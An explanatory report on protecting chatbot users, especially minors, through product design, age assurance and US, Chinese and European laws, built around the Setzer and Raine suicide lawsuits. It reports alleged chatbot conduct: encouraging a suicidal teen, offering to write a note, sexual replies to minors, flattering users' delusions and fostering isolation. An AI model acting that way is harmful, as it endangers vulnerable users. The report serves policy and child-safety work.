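# Protecting AI chatbot users through interface design and policy

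## Harms to chatbot users and where protection can act

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in everyday language. Most now run on a large language model, a system that has learned how to continue a conversation plausibly from enormous amounts of text. One way to protect users is to change the model so that it says different things. Another is to change the product and the rules around it, including who may use it, for how long, with which settings, and what happens when a user is in danger. Legislators have applied this second approach mainly to companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. The deaths of two American teenagers have shaped much of the debate about this approach.

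### Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

Sewell Setzer III, of Orlando, Florida, was 14 when he died by suicide on February 28, 2024. For about ten months he had been talking to characters on Character.AI, a service where users chat with invented personas. In the complaint that opened *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2024), his mother, Megan Garcia, says he started on April 14, 2023. By May or June he was spending more and more time alone in his bedroom and had quit the school basketball team. The school cited him six times for lateness because he could not wake up, and disciplined him once for falling asleep in class. Late in the year he began paying for the $9.99 monthly subscription with a card meant for vending-machine snacks. A therapist who saw him five times that November and December diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and advised less social media, without knowing that he used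 Character.AI. Many of his chats were sexual, and he wrote in his journal that he felt in love with one character. On February 23 his parents took his phone away after trouble at school. Five days later he found it and told the character he was coming home. It encouraged him, and he died moments later.

Adam Raine, of Orange County, California, began using ChatGPT, OpenAI's general assistant, for homework in September 2024, according to PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI over teen's ChatGPT-assisted death*. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Altman Sued Over ChatGPT’s Role in Teen’s Suicide* (2025) reports that he died on April 11, 2025. He was 16. In *Written Testimony*, his father, Raine (2025), described a homework helper that became a confidant and then a "suicide coach". According to the family's complaint, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*,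 OpenAI's systems flagged two or three of his messages a week for self-harm content in December 2024 and more than 20 a week by April. By March he was spending nearly four hours a day on the service.

These are allegations, and OpenAI disputes the central one. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reported that the company told the court ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death. OpenAI also said that he had described suicidal thoughts going back years before he used ChatGPT, and that it had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The public record is also incomplete. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), Garcia told senators that Character.AI's owner had withheld her son's last messages from her as trade secrets.

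Some of the replies in these accounts would be alarming even out of context. Sewell's mother, Garcia, alleges that a character brushed aside his doubts about a suicide plan, and Adam's father says that ChatGPT offered to write the note. But much of what the families describe would not raise concern on its own. Garcia says that on the last night, Sewell asked about coming home and the character replied, "Please do, my sweet king". A reviewer who saw only those two lines would probably take them for a love scene. If the reply had the effect Garcia believes it had, that was because of the ten months before it. The lost sleep, late mornings and abandoned basketball do not appear in any reply.

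### The harms, and what the studies can show

The two cases together include most of the harms at issue: emotional dependence, chatbot use that displaces sleep, school and friends, self-harm, and sexual content for minors. Dependence is the hardest to define, since many people take comfort from a chatbot without being harmed, and some lonely adults say it helps them. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, set the threshold at the point where reliance becomes increasingly intense, compulsive or exclusive, or starts to reduce the user's autonomy. Sexual content is different because the harm can depend on the user's age, and material that is entertainment for an adult can be abuse when the user is a minor.

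Chatbots can also harm users by reinforcing their delusions, though the evidence is thin. At a hearing recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, described his organisation's tests. When testers presented symptoms of psychosis, including a belief that they could predict the future, chatbots called it "truly remarkable". The tests don't measure how often chatbots strengthen real users' delusions.

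Estimates of how many people are exposed vary widely depending on what surveys ask. Nguyen and colleagues cite recent US surveys in which 12% of teenagers used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation; among adults, 10% used them for emotional support and 4% for companionship. Keesing and Sunderland (2025), in *Critical Questions for Congress in Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, report Common Sense Media's much higher figure of 72% of teenagers, which counts everyone who has used an AI companion at least once. About one in three rely on them for social interaction or relationships. Torney told the senators that three in four teenagers "are already using" companions, which goes further than the poll supports.

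Nguyen and colleagues had five annotators mark behaviours that suggest overreliance in 114 transcripts donated by 110 adult users of the companion services Character.AI and Replika. They found at least one such behaviour in 63.2% of the conversations and visible harm in 10.5%, or about twelve transcripts. The donors were self-selected, and the annotators could count only harm that surfaced in the text. The researchers also dropped 41 transcripts that consisted entirely of role-play. This was sensible, since a line spoken in character is weak evidence of the speaker's state of mind, but it might well have excluded a history like that of Sewell Setzer, who talked to his *Game of Thrones* characters under names like Aegon and Daenero.

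Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI and collected 4,664 chat sessions from 237 of them. Only 11.8% named companionship as their main reason for using it, yet 51% described their chatbot with words like "friend" or "romantic partner". Those who named companionship reported lower well-being (a regression coefficient of −0.48, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.70 to −0.25), and the association was stronger among those who used the chatbot intensively or confided in it a great deal. Overall, though, heavier use was associated with higher well-being. Why people use a chatbot therefore seems to matter as well as how long they use it, so time limits alone may not be enough to protect them.

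The evidence on teenagers is weaker in method but closer in content to the two cases. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had judged likely to come from 13- to 17-year-olds. In a check of 1,000 posts, about 95% of those the model labelled as teenage were labelled correctly, and it missed about a quarter of the teenage posts. Posters described comfort and a place to rehearse difficult conversations, but also chatbots replacing friends, trouble at school, and attachment they could not break. They felt guilt or grief even though they knew the companion was artificial, which casts doubt on AI disclosure reminders, the notices that tell users they are talking to an AI and not a person. Because the researchers searched for words about attachment, distress and quitting, the posts cannot show how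 common any of these experiences is. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found emotional attachment, along with embarrassment, in 22,374 discussions from Character.AI's Reddit forum. It also cannot show how common these experiences are, because people who post about a product are not a representative sample of its users.

Adam Raine first used ChatGPT for homework and later confided in it, and other users also confide in general-purpose chatbots. In *Digital Companionship*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 people who had used ChatGPT or Replika for more than three hours a week for at least a month, and interviewed 30 such users. Some treated ChatGPT as an emotional confidant, and some used Replika as a writing assistant. A rule that covers only products sold as companions would therefore miss some of the behaviour it is meant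 to address.

None of these studies can show that chatbots cause the harm. Zhang and colleagues found that people with smaller social networks were more likely to use Character.AI for companionship, so low well-being may lead people to use chatbots, chatbot use may lower well-being, or both. Distinguishing these possibilities requires randomly assigning people to different kinds or amounts of use, as trials on hours of use and loneliness have done. Nobody could ethically run such an experiment on suicide, so the evidence there will probably continue to come from case histories, company logs and comparisons of what happened before and after a rule took effect.

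### From developer to parent

Several parties are involved when a teenager uses a chatbot, and each can do something the others cannot. The developer trains the language model, and the operator makes the chatbot available to users. OpenAI does both. Character.AI used to do both as well, but according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, it switched in 2024 to building on other companies' models, such as Meta's Llama. The distribution platform is the app store or operating system through which users get the chatbot. The remaining parties are the user and, for a child, a parent.

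A developer can train the model to refuse sexual role-play with anyone who mentions being under 18. Sewell's mother alleges that the sexual replies continued after he gave his age in his chats. An operator can run a crisis protocol, a procedure for recognising talk of suicide or self-harm and directing the user to help. A distribution platform can pass an age signal, meaning the user's age range, to every app on the phone. The platform's age ratings are a cruder tool but still have some effect. Character.AI was rated 12+ in Apple's store until about July 2024, and when the rating rose to 17+, younger users left one-star reviews complaining that they could no longer get in. A parent can lock a setting so that the child cannot change it, and the user can accept or ignore a suggestion to stop for the night.

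Protection depends as much on what each party knows as on what it can do. Sewell's parents saw that he could not get up in the morning and his therapist saw a mood disorder, while the company held the chats. The Raines believed ChatGPT was a study tool, but according to the family, OpenAI's systems had recorded that Adam was 16 and that he called the chatbot his "primary lifeline". In both cases, the adults around the boy learned about the conversations only after his death.

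### Interface measures and output measures

An interface measure is a protection in the product around the model, such as a notice, a time limit, a default setting or an age check. An output measure changes or blocks what the model says. Adam's Law, a bill that California's legislature passed in 2026 and named after Adam Raine, contains both. According to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, the bill would turn on time limits for children, which only a parent could change. This is an interface measure. The bill would also make operators liable if they fail to take reasonable steps against sexually explicit replies to children, which is an output measure.

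Interface measures and output measures sometimes overlap. A rule forbidding a chatbot to discourage a child from taking a break would be an output measure on its face, because an inspector would look for violations in the model's words. Its purpose, however, would be to support an interface measure, since a break prompt (a dismissible message suggesting that the user stop for a while) achieves little if the chatbot then pleads with the child to stay. Adam's Law comes close to such a rule with its liability for manipulative replies that foster reliance and isolate a child from friends and family. Its limits on persistent memory, the chatbot's use of earlier conversations in later ones, are interface measures that also affect output, because the operator changes a setting and the model then has less of the child's history to draw on in its replies.

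The main reason to work on the interface is that harm which builds up over weeks is hard to see in any one output. In the transcripts that Nguyen and colleagues studied, most conversations contained some sign of overreliance, but only 9.8% of the users' messages did, so someone checking messages one at a time would find nothing in nine out of ten. The operator can also track totals over time. A weekly count shows the climb from two or three flagged messages a week to more than 20, and a daily cap, which cuts the user off after a set total of use in one day, can act on four hours of use without assessing what was said. However, the evidence for gradual harm is limited, and still relies heavily on a few long histories and on the families' accounts. Among the 63 donors in the same project whose chats carried usable timestamps, the median history covered only 0.1 days, or a couple of hours.

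The main reason to doubt interface protections is that they leave the model unchanged. Raine told the senators that ChatGPT kept "popping up cursory hotline resources" while it continued to engage with his son's plans. In its defence, OpenAI says ChatGPT directed his son to seek help more than 100 times. Both statements can be true, which should worry a designer who plans to add a helpline notice without changing the model. A Texas mother who testified as Jane Doe at the same Senate Judiciary Committee hearing had set screen time limits and parental controls, and her son had no social media. She said Character.AI still exposed him to sexual and emotional abuse for months, and that its chatbot called killing his parents an understandable response to their limiting his screen time.

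## Which chatbots and companies the laws cover

Adam Raine confided in a general assistant, ChatGPT. Whether a companion-chatbot law covers a product like that depends on how the law defines a companion chatbot, and legislators' definitions vary widely. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills introduced in 37 American states in 2026. An operator has to work out whether a law covers its product, what extra duties, if any, it has to minors, and by what date it must comply.

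### Four definitions of a companion chatbot

California defines a companion chatbot by what it can do, regardless of how the operator markets it. The definition comes from SB 243, a 2025 law, and the state kept it for Adam's Law (SB 1119), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 10, 2026. The lawyers Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that the system must give adaptive, humanlike responses and be "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship across multiple interactions. They conclude that the law probably also covers some general-purpose chatbots, if they can recall a user's past interactions and meet social needs when prompted. Memory matters because a chatbot without it can hardly sustain a relationship. But switching memory off for some users might not exempt a product, since the definition depends on what the system is capable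 of.

Five other states use broader wording. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, report that the laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction" through text, audio or video. The bot doesn't have to meet social needs or remember anything to be covered. Exemptions for business uses and for narrow functions, such as a limited feature in a video game, keep these laws from covering every online chatbot. Of the twelve state laws the three lawyers compared, only Hawaii's has no such exemptions.

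The first of New York's two laws, from 2025, covers "AI companions". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the second, which is much broader, on October 28, 2026. That law, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), applies to any generative AI system with a natural language interface that "provides ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs", including AI companions. It exempts chatbots for internal business use. It also exempts chatbots for customer service and for research or technical assistance, but only if they cannot respond on other topics.

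China's rules on humanlike AI services are the narrowest of the four because they apply only to services that offer ongoing emotional interaction. The table shows which laws would probably cover each of three kinds of product.

| Product | California | Colorado and four others | New York, 2026 law | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant with memory | Probably covered | Covered | Probably covered | Covered only if it offers ongoing emotional interaction |
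| Customer-service bot | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt only if it cannot leave its topic | Not covered |
| Romance app | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |

Nobody disputes that the laws cover romance apps. Customer-service bots are less clearly exempt than they look, because many companies now build them on general language models. An airline's refund bot would lose New York's exemption if a teenager could draw it into a conversation about a breakup, even if the airline never intended that. For general assistants, the New York text is broad and its exemptions are narrow, but Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) points out that no court or regulator has yet applied the text to a particular product.

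Broad definitions also protect people who confide in general assistants, but they can subject a homework helper to rules that legislators wrote for romantic companion chatbots. *AI Chatbot Features Unsafe for Minors* (2026), a memo from the Business Council, a New York employers' group, argued that an earlier draft of the bill would cover educational, research and general-purpose tools and effectively ban minors from them. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reported that technology companies were seeking wording in proposed laws that would exempt some of their key products.

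The duties fall on the operator, which California defines as anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to a user in the state and New York defines as the business that provides the chatbot to the user. A developer does not become an app's operator merely by training the model the app licenses. Character.AI therefore cannot pass its duties to Meta, even though it builds on models such as Meta's Llama. Seikouri's *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* warns that the same applies to any brand that uses a licensed model in its own chat window.

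### What an operator must know about a user's age

For users of every age, all twelve laws compared by Tobey and colleagues require operators to disclose that the user is talking to an AI and to maintain a crisis protocol. Most add duties towards minors, but these usually depend on what the operator knows about the user's age.

Under SB 243, the extra duties apply when the operator knows that the user is a minor. This gives operators an incentive not to find out. Sewell Setzer's mother alleges that he gave his age in his chats. On the same facts, a company sued under SB 243 could argue that it did not know the user's age because no employee had read the chats. Most of the twelve laws partly close this gap by also covering operators that have reason to know that a user is a minor.

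Colorado and Georgia go further and require operators to use commercially reasonable methods to estimate age. Georgia requires this only where it is proportionate to the risk that minors will reach features that may generate sexually explicit content. Adam's Law lets operators either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. A company that keeps children out altogether must still check ages and publish a description of how it does so, but it is exempt from the rest of the law's design and audit duties. Keeping children out could easily be cheaper for an operator with few young customers, so the law may also reduce the number of chatbots children can use.

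New York's 2026 law allows an operator to offer the restricted features only if the user is not a "covered minor" and the operator has used a permitted method to establish this. The law defines a covered minor as a user whom the operator actually knows to be under 18, which resembles the SB 243 standard. But an operator that never checks still breaches the law whenever it offers those features to a New Yorker, even if that person is an adult.

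### From disclosure to design duties and bans

The first American laws mainly require operators to disclose that the chatbot is not human and to refer users at risk of self-harm to help. According to Davis Polk's *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws*, New York's first law requires operators to tell users that they are not talking to a human and to have a reasonable protocol for detecting self-harm. California's SB 243 has similar requirements. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes SB 243 as the first such law with protections tailored to minors. Operators must tell users they know to be minors that the chatbot is an AI, remind them to take a break every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content.

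Rules like these are easy to follow and fairly easy to check, but they leave most of the product unchanged. By OpenAI's account, requiring the chatbot to refer users to a helpline would have added little in Adam Raine's case.

Adam's Law mainly regulates design. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), an operator that admits children must assess the risks to them before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, and must take measures that reasonably reduce those risks. It must also give children protective default settings that only a parent can change, and test every two years whether children and parents can find and use the safety features. Independent audits begin by 2029, although operators with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. Some of the smaller companion apps whose role-play and romance prompted the legislation may well fall below that threshold.

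The law also requires an operator to take "reasonable measures" to prevent fourteen kinds of chatbot behaviour towards children, including expressing romantic interest, discouraging breaks and telling a child to hide the chats from a parent.

Other measures are outright bans. The GUARD Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in Congress in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify users' ages. As introduced, it defined a companion as a chatbot whose design encourages simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapy, so a company offering a general assistant would have had more room to argue that the bill didn't cover it. China bans virtual partners for minors. New York instead lets minors use the chatbot but forbids twelve features. The table compares these measures with the nearest provisions of Adam's Law.

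| New York forbids, for minors | Nearest provision in Adam's Law |
|---|---|
| Suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or has emotions | Measures against claims to be human, sentient or capable of emotion |
| Stating or implying a personal or professional relationship, or authority over the user | Measures against romantic interest and claims of a unique relationship |
| Personal opinions or emotional appeals | Measures against seeking gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going; nothing on opinions |
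| Flattery or sycophancy | Measures against excessive praise, out of proportion to the context |
| Unprompted questions or remarks about the user's emotions | Measures against encouraging reliance on the chatbot for emotional support |
| Using health or personal information from an earlier session or more than twelve hours ago | Persistent memory off by default; a parent can change this |
| Deceiving minors about the chatbot's non-sentient nature | Periodic notice that the child is talking to an AI |
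| Other features simulating companionship or deceiving minors that the attorney general adds by regulation | None |
| Promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse | Measures against encouraging them |
| Encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of help | Measures against discouraging the child from confiding in adults, or encouraging concealment |
| Putting engagement ahead of safety guardrails | Measures against discouraging breaks or urging frequent returns |
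| Sexually explicit or child sexual abuse material | Measures against obscene or sexual abuse material |

Nine of the twelve items that New York calls "features" are kinds of output, meaning things the chatbot might say. The ban on deceiving minors about sentience is effectively a tenth, because the law defines such deception in terms of outputs. The other two are the memory rule and the attorney general's power to add features. An operator therefore cannot comply with the law just by removing a button or adding a notice.

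This matters because a language model doesn't produce the same words every time. An operator can train it to flatter less, but probably cannot guarantee that it will never flatter a child. California's "reasonable measures" standard allows for that. New York's list applies to a feature that produces the forbidden output "at any point" in an interaction. Seikouri relays the Future of Privacy Forum's concern that a single unexpected reply might make an operator liable. The law firm Fox Rothschild described New York as the first state set to prohibit such features outright.

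Some of the vagueness is serious. In another of the Forum's examples, cited by Seikouri, a child confides something and the chatbot replies that it is proud of the child for speaking up. A court might see that as ordinary kindness or as illegal flattery. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Forum, told the Associated Press that the wording leaves open "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (ABC News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026). The rule on opinions seems especially hard to follow. A 14-year-old who asks which of two opening paragraphs works better should presumably get an answer, yet "I prefer the second" looks like a personal opinion. Vagueness is a much weaker objection to the bans on sexual material or on promoting suicide, where few operators would want to argue for more room.

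If a child mentions a peanut allergy one day and asks about a candy bar containing peanuts the next, New York's memory rule may bar the chatbot from using what it knows to warn the child, the Forum suggests. The rule has no exception for safety or parental consent. In California, a parent could turn memory back on, and Adam's Law doesn't count information needed for the child's safety as persistent memory. New York's rule does address something that a notice cannot, since remembering what a child confides is a large part of what makes a chatbot feel like a friend. But a better rule would probably have let the chatbot remember the allergy.

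Connecticut's approach lies between design duties and a ban. According to Tobey and colleagues, an operator may not offer a companion bot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the bot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. An operator could take every reasonable precaution and still fail this test if the harm remains foreseeable.

Other jurisdictions rely more on general laws about online safety or AI. Australia comes closest to the American approach. Its industry codes, registered in 2025, require companion chatbot services to keep sexual and self-harm material from children. Britain's Online Safety Act was designed for search engines and services where users see each other's posts, so much of it did not apply to some one-to-one chatbots. In February 2026 the government said it would close this gap. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to make clear that people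 are dealing with an AI where this isn't obvious. It also prohibits systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age in ways likely to cause significant harm. This prohibition could cover a manipulative companion chatbot, but it is much less specific guidance for designers than a list of default settings.

### When the duties start

New York's first law has applied since November 5, 2025. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*, SB 243's core requirements start on January 1, 2026, and its annual reports on July 1, 2027. Hawaii's law is also in force. Tobey and colleagues list nine more states whose laws take effect in 2027: Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington.

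New York's second law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the text that Hochul signed. The Associated Press, Yanes (2026), in *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*, and LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, give the same date. Bot Mutiny found a news report that gave June 1 instead and could not reconcile it with the bill. It also noted that the governor's press release said only "in the coming months", and that the Senate's page for the bill lists an approval memo, which might change the date. A change is plausible because New York governors often sign a bill after agreeing with legislators to amend it the following year. Still, an operator would be unwise to plan for a later date without seeing an amendment.

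In California, Adam's Law deletes SB 243's three special duties towards minors and replaces them with much stronger ones. The replacements start on July 1, 2027, but the deletion has no delayed date, so it takes effect with the rest of the law on January 1, 2027. On the text of SB 1119 alone, the old duties therefore lapse for six months. During that time, California's companion-chatbot statutes would not specifically require an operator to give known minors the extra AI disclosure, show them break prompts or take measures against sexually explicit content.

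During the gap, operators must still tell any user who could reasonably mistake the chatbot for a human that it is artificial, and they must keep their suicide and self-harm protocols. Other laws also continue to apply, and another bill could restore the missing duties. An operator that already has these protections would gain little by removing them until July, and might later have to explain the decision to the parents of a child who came to harm. The duty to determine users' ages also has no July start date, so operators may have to find out which users are children from January, months before most of the duties owed to those children begin.

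### The fight in California and Congress

Before Adam's Law, California's legislature passed a bill that was closer to a ban. AB 1064, a 2025 bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of certain harms. Newsom vetoed it on October 13, 2025, the same day he signed SB 243, because he feared its broad restrictions could end up banning minors from these products altogether. Connecticut adopted a similar test the following year.

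Common Sense Media, which had backed AB 1064, then proposed a California ballot measure. OpenAI proposed its own, and the two combined their proposals in January 2026. The legislature acted instead, with SB 1119, which Bauer-Kahan coauthored. OpenAI supported the bill, which was named after a boy whose parents were suing the company over his death. The state senate gave the bill final approval on August 31 by a vote of 39 to 0.

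OpenAI's support fits the difference between the two states' approaches, though it doesn't show that the law is weak. As Seikouri observes, risk assessments and audits give a company a process it can point to when something goes wrong, whereas New York's list does not. Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, called the New York law deeply flawed. According to Seikouri, the group warned that companies might have to restrict tutoring tools and coding assistants, and that the law's vague wording raised free-speech concerns.

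Congress has moved more slowly, despite wide agreement that children need protection. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act 22–0, but the bill has not become law. In June 2026 the House passed a broader package on children's online safety 267–117. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* that the package left out the duty of care, a general obligation to prevent harm to young users, which senators considered essential. Its main chatbot provision appears to require telling users every three hours that they are talking to an AI, which would add little in states that already require such a disclosure.

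Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that a Senate committee advanced four proposals on addictive design and chatbots, and that several senators had called the House package "toothless". *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists two chatbot bills that had cleared committee: Senator Ted Cruz's CHATBOT Act and Senator Edward Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act. As of early December, the House and Senate had not agreed on a bill.

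Congress could override the state laws. Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, reported in June that the Trump administration was negotiating a deal to block state AI laws in return for federal age verification, the Kids Online Safety Act and a bill on digital replicas of people. Free-speech groups objected. House negotiators revised their own kids' internet safety package partly to meet Democrats' concerns about state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids' internet safety bill* (2026). Depending on its wording, an override could leave Adam's Law and New York's twelve prohibitions intact, or replace both with requirements much closer to a notice every three hours.

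## Establishing a user's age

Operators will probably have to learn more about their users' ages even if Congress overrides the state laws, since the proposed deal would add federal age verification. If Congress doesn't override them, new age duties start in California, Colorado and New York on January 1, 2027.

Methods of establishing a user's age or age range are called age assurance. A method can mistake a child for an adult (a false positive), which leaves the child without protections. It can also mistake an adult for a child, and the adult then loses features or has to provide a selfie or an identity document to get them back.

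### Asking the user

The least intrusive method is self-declaration, in which the user types in a birth date and the operator stores it. A child can get in by entering a false date, and some sign-up forms make this easier. Draft rules for Colorado's new chatbot law list a form that automatically fills in a birth date that makes the user over 18 among the signs that an operator is ignoring evidence of a user's age (Colorado Department of Law, 2026).

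A user who claims to be a minor is probably telling the truth, because an adult has little reason to tell a chatbot that they are 15. New York's 2026 law accepts self-declaration only from users who say they are minors. The Future of Privacy Forum (2026) told California's Department of Justice that self-declaration is weak alone but has a place in a layered sequence of checks. Asking for a user's age lets an operator identify children who answer honestly, with almost no loss of privacy, and keep the more intrusive checks for people who say they are adults.

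### Predicting age from behaviour

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction for ChatGPT's consumer plans on January 20, 2026 (Panzer, 2026, *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*). According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the signals it uses include the general topics a user talks about, the times of day they use the service, and how long the account has existed. OpenAI's announcement also lists the user's stated age.

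OpenAI already held most of this information but now uses it for a new purpose. Users who object can instead verify their age with Persona, an outside company, if their account offers that option. Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both, depending on the country, so this option can be more intrusive than the method the user objected to.

If the model estimates that a user is under 18, OpenAI moves the account to ChatGPT for Teens, a version with extra safeguards that it launched on August 18, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. This can happen even to someone who gave an adult birth date and has been using the adult version. They can keep using the teen version without verifying their age, but it may limit features and reduce content such as graphic violence and romantic role-play. Some adults may not mind being moved, because the teen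 version has no advertising.

OpenAI told Better Internet for Kids, a European Union website, that it would default to the under-18 version of ChatGPT when it was unsure of someone's age. But its age-estimation system classed minors as adults in about 12% of cases, according to The Decoder, which cited a Wall Street Journal report. With roughly 100 million under-age users a week, that would be about 12 million young people. The error rate may have fallen since, because OpenAI says it keeps refining the model. The company has indefinitely postponed a planned "Adult Mode" with erotic content.

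Cases where adults are mistaken for teenagers are harder to count. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were placed in teen mode and saw the process for leaving it as an invasion of privacy, but complaints can't be used to calculate an error rate.

A teenager can evade behavioural age prediction by using a parent's account, because most of its history comes from an adult. A new account has little history for the model to use. Even a correct age doesn't protect a user unless it changes what the product does. Adam Raine's family, for example, says that OpenAI's systems had recorded that he was 16.

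### The age signal from a phone or computer

California's Digital Age Assurance Act, a 2025 law amended in September 2026, makes the operating system ask for the user's age so that each app doesn't have to. The amended text (CalMatters, 2026) applies to new devices from January 1, 2027. When someone sets up an account on a phone or computer, the operating system must request the birth date or age of the device's main user. It then converts the answer into one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. When a user downloads and opens an app, the company behind the app must request the bracket, and the law then treats that company as knowing the user's age range.

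This method reveals very little about the user. The operating system's provider holds the birth date, and the chatbot's operator receives only an age bracket, which it is not allowed to share for purposes the law doesn't require.

Its accuracy depends on the person who sets up the device, because the law doesn't require anyone to check the answer. The law assumes that this person is an adult or the user's parent. A parent setting up a child's first phone has good reason to be truthful, and will often answer before the child has an app in mind. But a 15-year-old who sets up their own phone can claim to be 30, and a child who borrows a parent's tablet gets the parent's age bracket without lying.

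The California Department of Justice's *Initial Statement of Reasons*, which explains its draft age rules, nevertheless treats a signal of 18 or over as actual knowledge that the user is an adult. The operator then needs no further check unless it has clear and convincing information to the contrary. California would reject a birth date typed into a chatbot's sign-up form but accept one typed into the phone the chatbot runs on. This difference is defensible if parents usually set up the phones, but if teenagers do, they are still declaring their own age.

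The law also has gaps in coverage. Makers of operating systems have until July 1, 2027, to add the age question to devices set up before this January, and open-source operating systems are exempt. An earlier version of the amendment would have sent the signal to browsers and websites, but the final version names only app stores and app developers. If a user has the operator's app, the bracket carries over to the operator's website when the user logs in from the same device. An operator whose users have only visited its website gets no signal and needs another method.

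### Estimating age from a face

Facial age estimation requires a selfie. An algorithm trained on faces of known age estimates the user's age, and the operator compares the estimate with a cut-off. The image may go to an outside company. For ChatGPT, OpenAI uses Persona, which deletes the image within seven days and sends OpenAI only a birth date or an estimated age.

Suppose an algorithm's age estimates follow a bell curve around the true age with a standard deviation of 3 years, so about two-thirds of them are within 3 years of the truth. A 16-year-old passes a cut-off of 18 if the algorithm overestimates their age by at least 2 years, which happens about 25% of the time. With a cut-off of 21, the overestimate has to be at least 5 years, which happens about 5% of the time.

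| True age | Passes a cut-off of 18 | Passes a cut-off of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 9% | 1% |
| 16 | 25% | 5% |
| 17 | 37% | 9% |
| 19 | 63% | 25% |
| 25 | 99% | 91% |

The stricter cut-off keeps out most 16-year-olds, but it sends about 75% of 19-year-olds to a further check, usually of an identity document. Moving the cut-off reduces errors for one age group only by increasing them for the other. To reduce errors for both, the operator needs a better algorithm or a second source of evidence.

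The California Department of Justice's May 2026 draft of the *Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act Regulations* suggests where a regulator might want the cut-off. Its example of an acceptable method passes at most 2% of 14- and 15-year-olds, 8% of 16-year-olds and 15% of 17-year-olds. The algorithm in the table would far exceed those rates with a cut-off of 18 but stay within them with a cut-off of 21. OpenAI's reported 12% would probably exceed them too, because a population with equal numbers of users at each age from 13 to 17, passing at these maximum rates, would have an overall false-positive rate of only about 6%.

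Real algorithms are roughly as accurate as the invented one on average. NIST, the American standards agency, reports the mean absolute error, the average number of years by which estimates are too high or too low. This error would be about 2.4 years for the bell curve above. In 2014 the most accurate algorithm NIST tested had an error of 4.3 years. Biometric Update's *Age estimation leaders emerge in NIST evaluation* gives 2.76 years for the leading algorithm on application photos in October 2024, averaged over both sexes and 13 ages.

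Results for teenagers were somewhat better. According to Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans*, the British company Yoti had an error of 1.88 years for ages 13 to 16. If those errors also followed a bell curve, about 20% of 16-year-olds would still pass a cut-off of 18. Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance* reports that, in a January 2026 update, NIST also showed how error varies with the number of pixels between the pupils, which matters for users who have a cheap camera or sit far from it.

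But averages can hide large errors. In the invented example, only about 0.4% of 17-year-olds would pass a cut-off of 25. Biometric Update reported that in the first results from NIST's current evaluation, published in 2024, between 4.7% and 35.3% of under-age faces in application photos passed that cut-off, depending on the algorithm. Some algorithms evidently overestimated young people's ages by many years far more often than a bell curve would predict. One of the study's authors told NIST there was "room for improvement across the board", and later algorithms have improved. But the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2025), a digital-rights group that opposes age checks, still cites NIST false-positive rates above 40% for 17-year-olds.

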